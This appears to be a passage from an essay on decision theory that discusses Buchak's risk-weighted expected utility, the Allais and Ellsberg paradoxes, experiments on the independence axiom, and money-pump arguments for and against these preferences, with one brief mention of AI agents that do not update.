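The usual method gives the same answer, and an expected utility maximiser narrowly prefers the start-up. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) keeps this sum but passes each probability through a risk function, r. If x₁ is the worst outcome, xₙ is the best, and pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ, then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

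When r(p) = p, this is expected utility. When r(p) = p², Buchak's usual example, the start-up scores 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, and the agent takes the stable job. When r is the square root of p, the start-up scores 4.88. A convex risk function, such as p², gives unlikely improvements less than proportional weight and makes the agent risk-avoidant, while a concave one, such as the square root, makes her risk-inclined.

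An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. This is because the chance that both draws reach a given level of utility is the square of the chance that one does.

The function r must strictly increase from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If it were flat between 10% and 20%, doubling a 10% chance of a prize could add nothing to a lottery's value, and if it fell there, doubling the chance would make the lottery worse. Because r increases, REU respects stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching each level of utility is at least as high, and for some level is higher. Each weight in the dominant lottery's sum is then at least as large as the corresponding weight in the other's, and at least one is larger, so the dominant lottery has the higher REU.

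Buchak proves a representation theorem for her rule, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for theirs. If an agent's preferences satisfy a set of axioms that is weaker overall than the set for expected utility, then she maximises REU. Her preferences also settle exactly what her probabilities and her risk function are, and they settle her utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit. Buchak and defenders of expected utility can therefore argue about the axioms without assuming that risk functions exist in people's heads.

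### Allais and Ellsberg preferences

With r(p) = p², u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 2, Allais's lotteries score as follows:

| Lottery | Sum | REU |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) | 0.9901 |
| L3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |

The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which are the Allais preferences. She prefers L1 to L2 if 0.9801 + 0.01 × [u($5M) − 1] < 1, that is, if u($5M) < 2.99. She prefers L4 to L3 if 0.01 × u($5M) > 0.0121, that is, if u($5M) > 1.21. She therefore has the Allais preferences for any u($5M) between 1.21 and 2.99. This range includes the 2.24 of the square-root agent, who chose L2 and L4 when she maximised expected utility.

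In both choices, the bolder option gives up one percentage point of the chance of winning. As with Tversky and Kahneman's weights, this loss matters more in the first choice, where the weight falls by 0.0199, than in the second, where it falls by 0.0021. Independence fails because replacing the shared $1M with $0 moves that percentage point from the very bottom of the ranking to near the top, where a risk-avoidant agent cares less about it.

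REU cannot yield Ellsberg preferences. If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, the REU of each bet is r(p), where p is its probability of winning. Any increasing r gives the same preferences between these bets, because the agent always prefers the one she thinks is more likely to win. Red would again have to be both more and less probable than black. To get Ellsberg preferences, one has to give up Buchak's assumption that the agent assigns each event a single probability, as maxmin expected utility does.

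### Redescribing the outcomes

One can accommodate Allais preferences without giving up independence by counting regret as part of the outcome. Someone who chooses L2 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing when she could have had a certain million, and she may feel a regret that someone who loses L4 would not. If "$0 after passing up a sure million" is a worse outcome than plain $0, then L2 and L4 have different worst outcomes, and independence no longer connects the two choices.

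This requires a good deal of regret. If z is the utility of the regretful $0, preferring L1 to L2 requires 1 > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.89 + 0.01z. If u($5M) is 2, z must be below −9, which puts the regretful $0 more than nine times as far below plain $0 as $1M is above it. If u($5M) is 1.2, z only has to be below −1.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give this strategy a formal basis. Their utilities depend on what the chosen option yields and on what the alternatives would have yielded. They prove that preferences over these enlarged outcomes satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although the same preferences can violate the axioms when outcomes include only the prizes received. To illustrate, they take the $3,000 and $4,000 problem, treat the lotteries as independent, and add to each prize y a regret term, 1 −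 e^(−λ(y − y′)), where y′ is what the other lottery paid. The usual choices follow if λ is at least 0.003. But at that value, getting nothing when the other lottery paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000, so this particular function is implausible as psychology.

Buchak's objection to redescription is a dilemma. If the theorist may divide outcomes as finely as she likes and give them any utilities, she can attribute to an agent any number of utility functions and any probability function. Calling the agent an expected utility maximiser then tells us almost nothing. Buchak argued that a theorist who accepts enough restrictions to prevent this can't assign utilities consistently.

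Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, developed a position between the two. Starting from the REU calculation, he treats an outcome together with the lottery that produced it as a new, finer outcome. The new outcome's utility is the old utility multiplied by its decision weight and divided by its probability. Expected utility multiplies by the probability again, which cancels the division, so the sum equals the lottery's REU.

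Ties caused a difficulty because an outcome's new utility could depend on how tied outcomes were ordered. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* gives the example of a lottery with outcomes of utility 3, 5, 5 and 6, at probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and r(p) = p². The two middle outcomes can be ranked in either order. The one with probability 0.2 has a new utility of 6 if it is ranked first of the two and 5 if it is ranked second. Pettigrew avoids the inconsistency by pooling outcomes with equal utility before calculating, so both middle outcomes get 5.5. He concludes that Buchak is right about which preferences are rational but wrong to think that they refute expected utility theory.

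Buchak accepts that the construction is consistent. Her reply is that the new utilities have no stable order. The zero of the old utility scale is arbitrary, so lowering all four utilities by the same amount should change nothing. But it changes the order of the new ones:

| Old utilities | New: worst outcome | New: middle outcomes | New: best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
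| 0, 2, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best outcome can rank last, second or first without any change in the agent's preferences among lotteries. If there is a fact about how she ranks these outcomes, the new utilities can't be tracking it. This seems decisive against reading them as measures of what she wants. The objection doesn't affect the regret version, since a person can recognise regret in herself, but that version covers only people who would feel it. We still need a different theory for an agent who chose L1 because she cares about the worst case and would feel no regret if she lost.

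### Estimating what an option is worth

Pettigrew also has a direct argument for expected utility, which he had sketched in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He argues that a person who violates the theory has preferences that don't match her best estimates of what her options are worth. Buchak illustrates the argument with a fair coin and three options: a bet on heads that pays 100 units of utility or nothing, a matching bet on tails, and not betting, which is worth 50. An expected utility maximiser values all three at 50, while an agent with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25.

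If the coin lands heads, the squared differences between the first agent's estimates and the actual payoffs add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, and the second agent's add up to 5,625 + 625 = 6,250. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so the second agent's estimates are worse either way. Pettigrew proves that for any estimates that depart from expected utility, some set of expected utility values is closer to the truth in every possible state.

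Buchak answers that the agent doesn't choose a dominated option. The agent declines both bets, which is a perfectly good choice. Nor does the agent regard all errors as equal, since overvaluing a bet that pays nothing matters more to her than undervaluing one that pays 100. More basically, Buchak denies that an option's REU is an estimate of its payoff. It ranks the option as a means to the agent's ends, and using a distance measure that treats all errors alike already assumes risk neutrality. That seems right, but Buchak concedes that her agent then can't be trying to estimate accurately what her options will bring, although it is natural to think that decision-makers do this.

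### When the outcomes are whole lives

A million dollars is valuable only for what it brings, which depends on health, family, lawsuits and much else, so even L1 is a gamble. Expected utility maximisers can ignore this because they can replace any part of a gamble with its average utility without changing the total, but Buchak's agent can't ignore it. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give the example of a lottery with equal chances of utility 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², its REU is 5/9. Merging the two worse outcomes into one, valued at their own REU of 1/4, lowers the total to 4/9. Buchak therefore holds that her rule applies only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to cover everything the agent cares about.

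Thoma and Weisberg apply it to Allais's lotteries on those terms. They replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on utility 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², L1 now scores 0.887 and L2 scores 0.900, while L4 still beats L3, so the agent makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser. Making her more cautious by raising the exponent didn't recover the Allais preferences, because she switched from L4 to L3 before she switched from L2 to L1. They could recover those preferences with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an exponent slightly above 2, but then the agent must believe there is less than a one in 10²³ chance that a life with the million will be no better than the one she expected without it.

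In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) lowers u($5M) to 1.3 and makes the curves lopsided. On the new curves, a life with $1M will probably be great but has a long tail of worse possibilities, and a life without it will probably be fine but has a long tail of better ones. With these changes, r(p) = p² yields Allais preferences at a spread of 0.17.

In 2020, Thoma and Weisberg replied that this figure is a scale parameter, which equals the standard deviation only for symmetrical curves. The lopsided curve's standard deviation is about 0.106, barely more than the value Buchak had agreed was too small. The curve raises the chance that the agent ends up no better off with the million than she expected to be without it to about 3 in 10 million, which is thousands of times smaller than a middle-aged person's chance of dying within the year. They also saw no reason for the curve to be lopsided,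 since money makes the best lives more likely as well as the worst ones less likely.

Buchak's other reply is that Allais's problem is a thought experiment, and people who answer it treat the million as a fixed good. Their reasoning is sound for the choice they are imagining, and REU captures it. If the choice they really face is messier, they are misapplying good reasoning. She cites a small study by Adam Oliver (2003), who put Allais's problem in terms of health. Of the 38 subjects, 14 showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those explained both choices. Two of the seven gave reasons that suggest Buchak's kind of weighting, two gave reasons that suggest unstable valuations of the outcomes, and three gave reasons of both kinds.

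This reply keeps REU as a theory of an idealised choice, but Thoma and Weisberg soon pointed out that nobody ever makes a choice with no other uncertainty in her life. If people misapply the reasoning in nearly every real decision, it is unclear why we should trust their intuitions about the ideal one, and the theory no longer vindicates the ordinary cautious person it was meant to defend.

### The long run

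Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, reaches a similar conclusion about everyday risks. Her example comes from Samuelson, who offered a colleague a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. REU appears to explain this well. If he values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p², one toss is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 to him, but even three are worth taking, and a hundred are worth more than $4,000.

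But people face many modest gambles over their lives, on investments, commutes and restaurants. As independent gambles accumulate, their REU per gamble approaches their expected utility per gamble. An agent who picks the best plan for the whole series and sticks to it will therefore choose roughly as an expected utility maximiser would, and will accept the single toss after all. She could refuse it if she considered each gamble alone. Thoma objects that her choices would then depend on how she happened to group her decisions, and the risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk.

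In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves a precise version of the convergence and shows its limits. The convergence need not occur when two options have the same average value, and for any fixed number of later gambles, there are stakes high enough to prevent it. It may also come too late for someone who is very risk-avoidant or near the end of her life.

One of Wilkinson's examples is a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and taking a 1% chance of curing 101. Wilkinson calculates that an agent with r(p) = p² would switch to the gamble if she faced the choice 11 times. This can't be right, because 11 gambles still leave a 90% chance that nobody is cured, and their REU is about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 from choosing the certain cure each time. The switch takes more than 300,000 repetitions, which makes Wilkinson's case much stronger. Thoma's argument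 works for small, frequent gambles with clearly different averages, like the coin toss. It has little force against caution about long shots or about once-in-a-lifetime choices, such as Allais's choices involving millions.

### Infinite weights

The most cautious rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. (Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is based on the worst probability distribution, not the worst outcome.) Maximin corresponds to a risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1. Because this function is flat, an agent who follows it violates dominance. She is indifferent between L2 and L4, which have the same worst outcome, although L2 is plainly better.

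In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) keeps r strictly increasing but lets it rise to infinity instead of stopping at 1. The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so the agent always prefers the lottery with the better minimum. When two lotteries have the same minimum, the minimums cancel out, and she compares the remaining outcomes by their finite weights. She therefore respects dominance, as Buchak's agents do. Of Buchak's axioms, she violates only the two that rule out infinite weights.

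One of Easwaran's functions is r(p) = −log(1 − p). An agent who uses it prefers L1 to L2 however much she values $5M, because only L2 could leave her with nothing. L3 and L4 could both leave her with nothing, so she compares their values, which are 0.117 for L3 and 0.105 × u($5M) for L4. She therefore has Allais preferences for any value of u($5M) above about 1.11.

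## Whether breaking independence is irrational

When Allais presented his lotteries to Savage in 1952, Savage chose L1 and L4, violating his own sure-thing principle. He admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he still felt drawn to both choices, but he reconsidered them after setting the lotteries out as a table of a hundred tickets. Leaving aside tickets 12–100, he decided that he would not give up an outright gift of the smaller prize for a 10-in-11 chance of the larger one. He therefore kept L1 but switched from L4 to L3, writing that he had "corrected an error".

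The table shows that the two choices conflict, but not which one to change. Someone who prefers the ten chances in eleven could instead keep L4 and switch from L1 to L2. Savage had also developed the theory that he revised his choice to fit, so it would help to know what other people do.

### Second thoughts in the laboratory

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six axioms as picture rules about coloured circles, each circle standing for an unspecified lottery. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries that tend to provoke violations. Participants who broke a rule they had adopted were shown the rule beside the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.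 Any of these decisions could determine the participant's payment.

For independence, 83% adopted the rule, and three quarters of them went on to break it at least once. They changed their lotteries to fit the rule in 34% of the 96 violations and dropped the rule in 16%. In 47%, they left the conflict standing. (The study's headline figures of 47% for changing lotteries and 13% for dropping the rule pool all six axioms.)

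People who changed something thus sided with independence by about two to one. But Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, to check whether people just like following rules. Only 14% adopted the opposite of independence, under which anyone who prefers A to B must prefer the mixture that contains B. In an online version with 500 people, though, those who had adopted this perverse rule changed their lotteries to fit it in 31% of violations and dropped it in 22%, similar to the 31% and 24% for independence. If people change their choices to fit a perverse rule as readily as a sensible one, those changes are weak evidence for the sensible one. Online participants who did well on a test of checking one's first intuitions also dropped independence about as often as they changed their lotteries.

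Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time and found no evidence that people regard violations of independence as mistakes. Their own experiment, with 451 people, supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's general conclusion, but it tested a different axiom, under which adding a third option should not change which of two options a person prefers.

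Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came closer to Allais's own problem by testing branch independence. Under this axiom, a preference between two lotteries should not change when a payoff they share is replaced by another, as when tickets 12–100 go from $1M to $0. Nielsen and Rehbeck had recorded only 22 violations of the axiom. Their participants changed their lottery choices in 55% of these cases and never simply dropped the axiom.

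Herweg and colleagues suspected that the earlier design was biased in favor of the axioms, because it set them beside absurd opposites and let only people who had adopted a rule revise. They left out the opposites and let everyone revise. They also showed what both lotteries would pay on the same random number, so that participants could see what they might regret. Of 237 participants, 40% adopted branch independence. Among those who broke it and ended up with a clear position, 91% rejected the rule and kept their choices, while 9% accepted the rule and changed their choices to follow it. The split was nearly the same among another 112 people who saw a plainer display.

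These violations are probably less deliberate than they look. Participants counted as "rejecting" the rule if they preferred to choose for themselves, which they might do even if they agreed with it. Among participants who had adopted branch independence at the outset, the share of violations classed as deliberate fell to 62.5%, a majority that could be due to chance.

Even a clean result could show only whether people endorse their choices on reflection, and we would still need a reason why they should or shouldn't. If everybody revised towards independence, Allais preferences would be mistakes by the standards of the people who have them. But the revisions might be due to the presentation, since a ticket table draws attention to the shared column and a list of overall chances draws attention to the certainty of L1. If nobody revised, that would not vindicate Allais, because Nielsen and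 Rehbeck's participants also left 49% of their violations of stochastic dominance unrevised, and nobody in this debate defends those.

### A money pump against Allais preferences

A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent who knows what is coming pays for something she could have kept for free. It is meant to give a reason to think that breaking independence is irrational. Gustafsson adapts an argument of Raiffa's into a pump that works on anyone with Allais preferences.

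A fair coin will decide which lottery the agent holds. If it lands heads, she gets L3, the 11% chance of $1M. If it lands tails, she gets L2, which almost certainly pays at least $1M. After the toss, a trader will offer to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for a fee of, say, $2. She prefers L4 to L3 and L1 to L2, so she will accept either offer if the fee is small enough. Before the toss, the trader also offers to leave without proposing a swap if she pays $1.

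| Before any fees | $5M | $1M | $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps: L3 on heads, L2 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Both swaps: L4 on heads, L1 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The swaps do not change her overall chances. For Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² and u($5M) = 2, both rows have a risk-weighted expected utility of 0.305. Once the coin has landed, however, she gains 0.0079 by swapping after heads or 0.0099 by swapping after tails. She foresees that she will end up with the same chances as before, less $2, so she pays the trader $1 to leave, although she could have kept her original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

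An expected utility maximiser can't get into this position. If she prefers L1 to L2, she doesn't prefer L4 to L3, so she swaps only after tails, and she already favours doing so before the toss.

The money pump requires little of the agent's preferences. She must be willing to pay some small amount to get what she prefers, and she must prefer one gamble to another if the chances are the same and every outcome is better. Buchak accepts an even stronger dominance principle. The controversial premises are about choice over time.

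One assumption is that what the agent should do at any point depends only on what she can still reach. If only L3 and L4 remain after the coin lands heads, it doesn't matter that it might have landed tails.

The argument also assumes that she can foresee her own choices, but only to a limited extent. Critics of reasoning backwards from the end of a sequence object that it requires an agent to trust her future rationality even after she has acted irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this objection because paying the $1 ends the sequence. If it were rational to refuse the trader's first offer, the agent would reach the swaps without having made a mistake, so she could expect to choose rationally there and would accept them. Refusing would then leave her $2 down instead of $1 down, so it would not be rational after all.

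Finally, Gustafsson must link exploitation to irrationality. He holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and that preferences which would force an agent to do so in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. It doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a trader, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. Gustafsson accepts that paying $1 is sensible given the swaps to come, but he faults the preferences that left the agent with no better option.

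### Keeping to a plan

Machina denied in 1989 that only the remaining options matter. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. When Abigail wins the toss, the mother wants to give her the treat rather than toss again. Her options look the same as they did before the toss, but the risk that Benjamin has already borne still counts.

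An agent facing the trader could reason the same way. If the coin lands heads, she could treat L3 as what is left of a larger gamble that also contained L2, and refuse the swap because the whole gamble was better without the fees. Someone who rejects independence already thinks that the value of one part of a gamble can depend on the other parts. Machina saw no reason for her to stop thinking so once the coin has landed, and he regarded requiring her to stop as assuming independence again, this time for choices over time.

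Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail simply gets the treat". That seems right, but a similar difference is hard to find in the trader's case, where a million dollars won after heads is worth as much as any other million. Still, this contrast between the two cases doesn't answer Machina's more general point that the money-pump argument assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

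The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a related strategy, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start, which here is to refuse every offer, and carries it out even when she later prefers not to. She keeps her gamble and pays nothing. Gustafsson argues that resolute choice loses its appeal once we ask how she manages to act against her later preferences.

If she refuses the swap after heads while preferring, all things considered, to accept it, she is choosing against her own preference. She adopted the plan because it was better than paying the trader $1, but the alternative is now L4 for a $2 fee, which she prefers to L3. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she escapes by giving up the preferences that Gustafsson was attacking. If the plan instead makes it impossible for her to swap, she has used an option that the original problem does not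 contain.

She might also care about keeping to her plans, or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson thinks it isn't rational to care about either for its own sake. Having adopted a plan is no reason to continue with it once the reasons for it have lapsed, and a missed chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

Gustafsson's objection to changing one's preferences is convincing. The charge of choosing against one's own preference is weaker, because it assumes that after heads the agent prefers L4 to L3 just as she would if she had never faced anything else, and Machina's agent doesn't. To exclude her, Gustafsson has to restrict what a rational person may care about, and he grants that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision. To avoid the pump, she has to give weight to a possibility that can no longer occur, which many people will find odd enough, but she doesn't contradict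 herself by doing so.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the assumption that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility. It draws on a remark by the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant about agents that do not update, meaning that they still care about possibilities their observations have ruled out. Such an agent could refuse the trader's swaps, whereas one that only foresaw its later choices would pay the $1.

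### Turning down a bonus

Buchak thinks that an agent who follows her rule may be resolute, but she also defends an agent who uses sophisticated choice, which means predicting your own later choices and taking them into account when choosing now. Briggs objected that such an agent adopts a dominated strategy.

To apply the objection to the ticket table, suppose Buchak's agent, who prefers L1 to L2, is about to choose between them. Somebody offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is among 1–11, and to pay her a small bonus if she listens. If it is, she will be choosing between $1M for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5M. With the utilities used above, the risky option is worth 1.65 to her and the sure million is worth 1, so she will take the risk. If the winning ticket is among 12–100, she gets $1M either way. Listening therefore amounts to choosing L2 plus the bonus, and if the bonus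 is worth less than 0.0099, she prefers plain L1 and turns down the offer. Yet she could have accepted the offer and still chosen L1, which would have left her better off by the bonus whichever ticket won.

Buchak replies that "L1 plus the bonus" was never available to the agent, because at the start she can only choose whether to listen and can't make her later choice in advance. Briggs answers that the agent can still get it by taking each step when she comes to it, even though she can never choose the whole strategy at once.

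According to Buchak, this depends on what an agent is. On one view, she is a series of selves, each of which decides for itself and treats the others' choices much as it would treat other people's. Sophisticated choice fits this view naturally. Two people can each do their best and still reach a result that both like less than some alternative, and most game theorists call neither of them irrational. On the other view, she is a single agent who extends through time and chooses whole plans. Resolute choice makes sense on this view, and it gets her L1 with the bonus. Buchak sees no good reason to demand sophisticated choice and also blame the agent for missing a plan that only a resolute agent could carry out.

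Gustafsson rejects a similar comparison with other people. He points out that players who do badly together in a prisoner's dilemma want different things, whereas the agent's earlier and later selves have the same preferences and ought to be able to coordinate. But ranking lotteries the same way doesn't guarantee that the two selves will agree here. Only the later self knows about the ticket, and for someone with Allais preferences that difference is enough to make them disagree.

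Buchak's reply is consistent, but she concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and also thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated strategy must reject her theory. The theory is also meant to describe how to pursue one's ends well, yet an agent who turns down free money to stay ignorant seems to pursue them badly. Buchak suggests that resolute choice may be the better option if a person's selves are more closely united than separate people are.

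### Paying not to learn

Gustafsson's 2022 money pump also covers Ellsberg preferences, but only by treating the unknown proportion of balls as a definite probability. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) avoid that assumption in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*.

Their argument is easiest to follow with Ellsberg's two urns. The agent would rather bet on the fifty-fifty urn than on the one whose mix is unknown, whichever colour she bets on. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn, and the agent is about to learn whether the two balls have the same colour.

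If the two balls match in colour, a bet on either colour wins with one urn exactly when it wins with the other, so she has no reason to prefer either urn. If they differ, a bet on either colour from the fifty-fifty urn wins exactly when a bet on the other colour from the unknown urn does. Then if she still prefers the fifty-fifty urn for red, she must prefer the unknown urn for black, which reverses her original preference about black. If she doesn't, she has lost her original preference about red. So she knows in advance that, for at least one colour, her preference for the fifty-fifty urn will disappear whatever she hears.

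The effect can be large under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. Suppose that the agent values each dollar equally, is sure that the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100, and updates each of her probability distributions separately when she learns something. A $100 bet on red is worth $50 to her with the fifty-fifty urn and $40 with the unknown one. Whether she hears that the two drawn balls match in colour or that they differ, the chance that the fifty-fifty urn produced red becomes anything from 40% to 60%, depending on the mix in the other urn. Both bets are then worth $40 to her.

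Suppose she holds the bet on the fifty-fifty urn with a $1 charge, and after the news she may exchange it for an uncharged bet on red from the unknown urn. She will accept, because the two bets will then look equally good apart from the charge. By her current valuation, the exchange would leave her with a bet worth $40 instead of one worth $49. She would therefore pay almost $9 more not to hear the news, even though she could hear it and keep her bet at no extra cost.

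Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent can compare all her options consistently and that, once she has learned something, only the payoffs in the remaining possibilities affect her preferences. They do not assume the sure-thing principle, and many theories that reject it can accept these assumptions. A variant of the pump exploits agents who don't look ahead. It does not apply to someone who uses ambiguity only to break ties. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that the standard objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability must still be answered.

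Ellsberg denied that ambiguity-averse behaviour amounts to "throwing away utility", as it would if it led people to choose dominated strategies. He was right about single choices between bets, but over a sequence of choices he is right only if the agent can keep to a plan. In the example, the agent could listen, accept the exchange if the colours match, and refuse it if they differ. She would then win exactly when the fifty-fifty urn produced red, a chance of one half whatever the other urn contains, and would sometimes save the $1 as well. But if the colours differ, the plan requires her to turn down a bet that is $1 better than her own, judged only by what is still possible.
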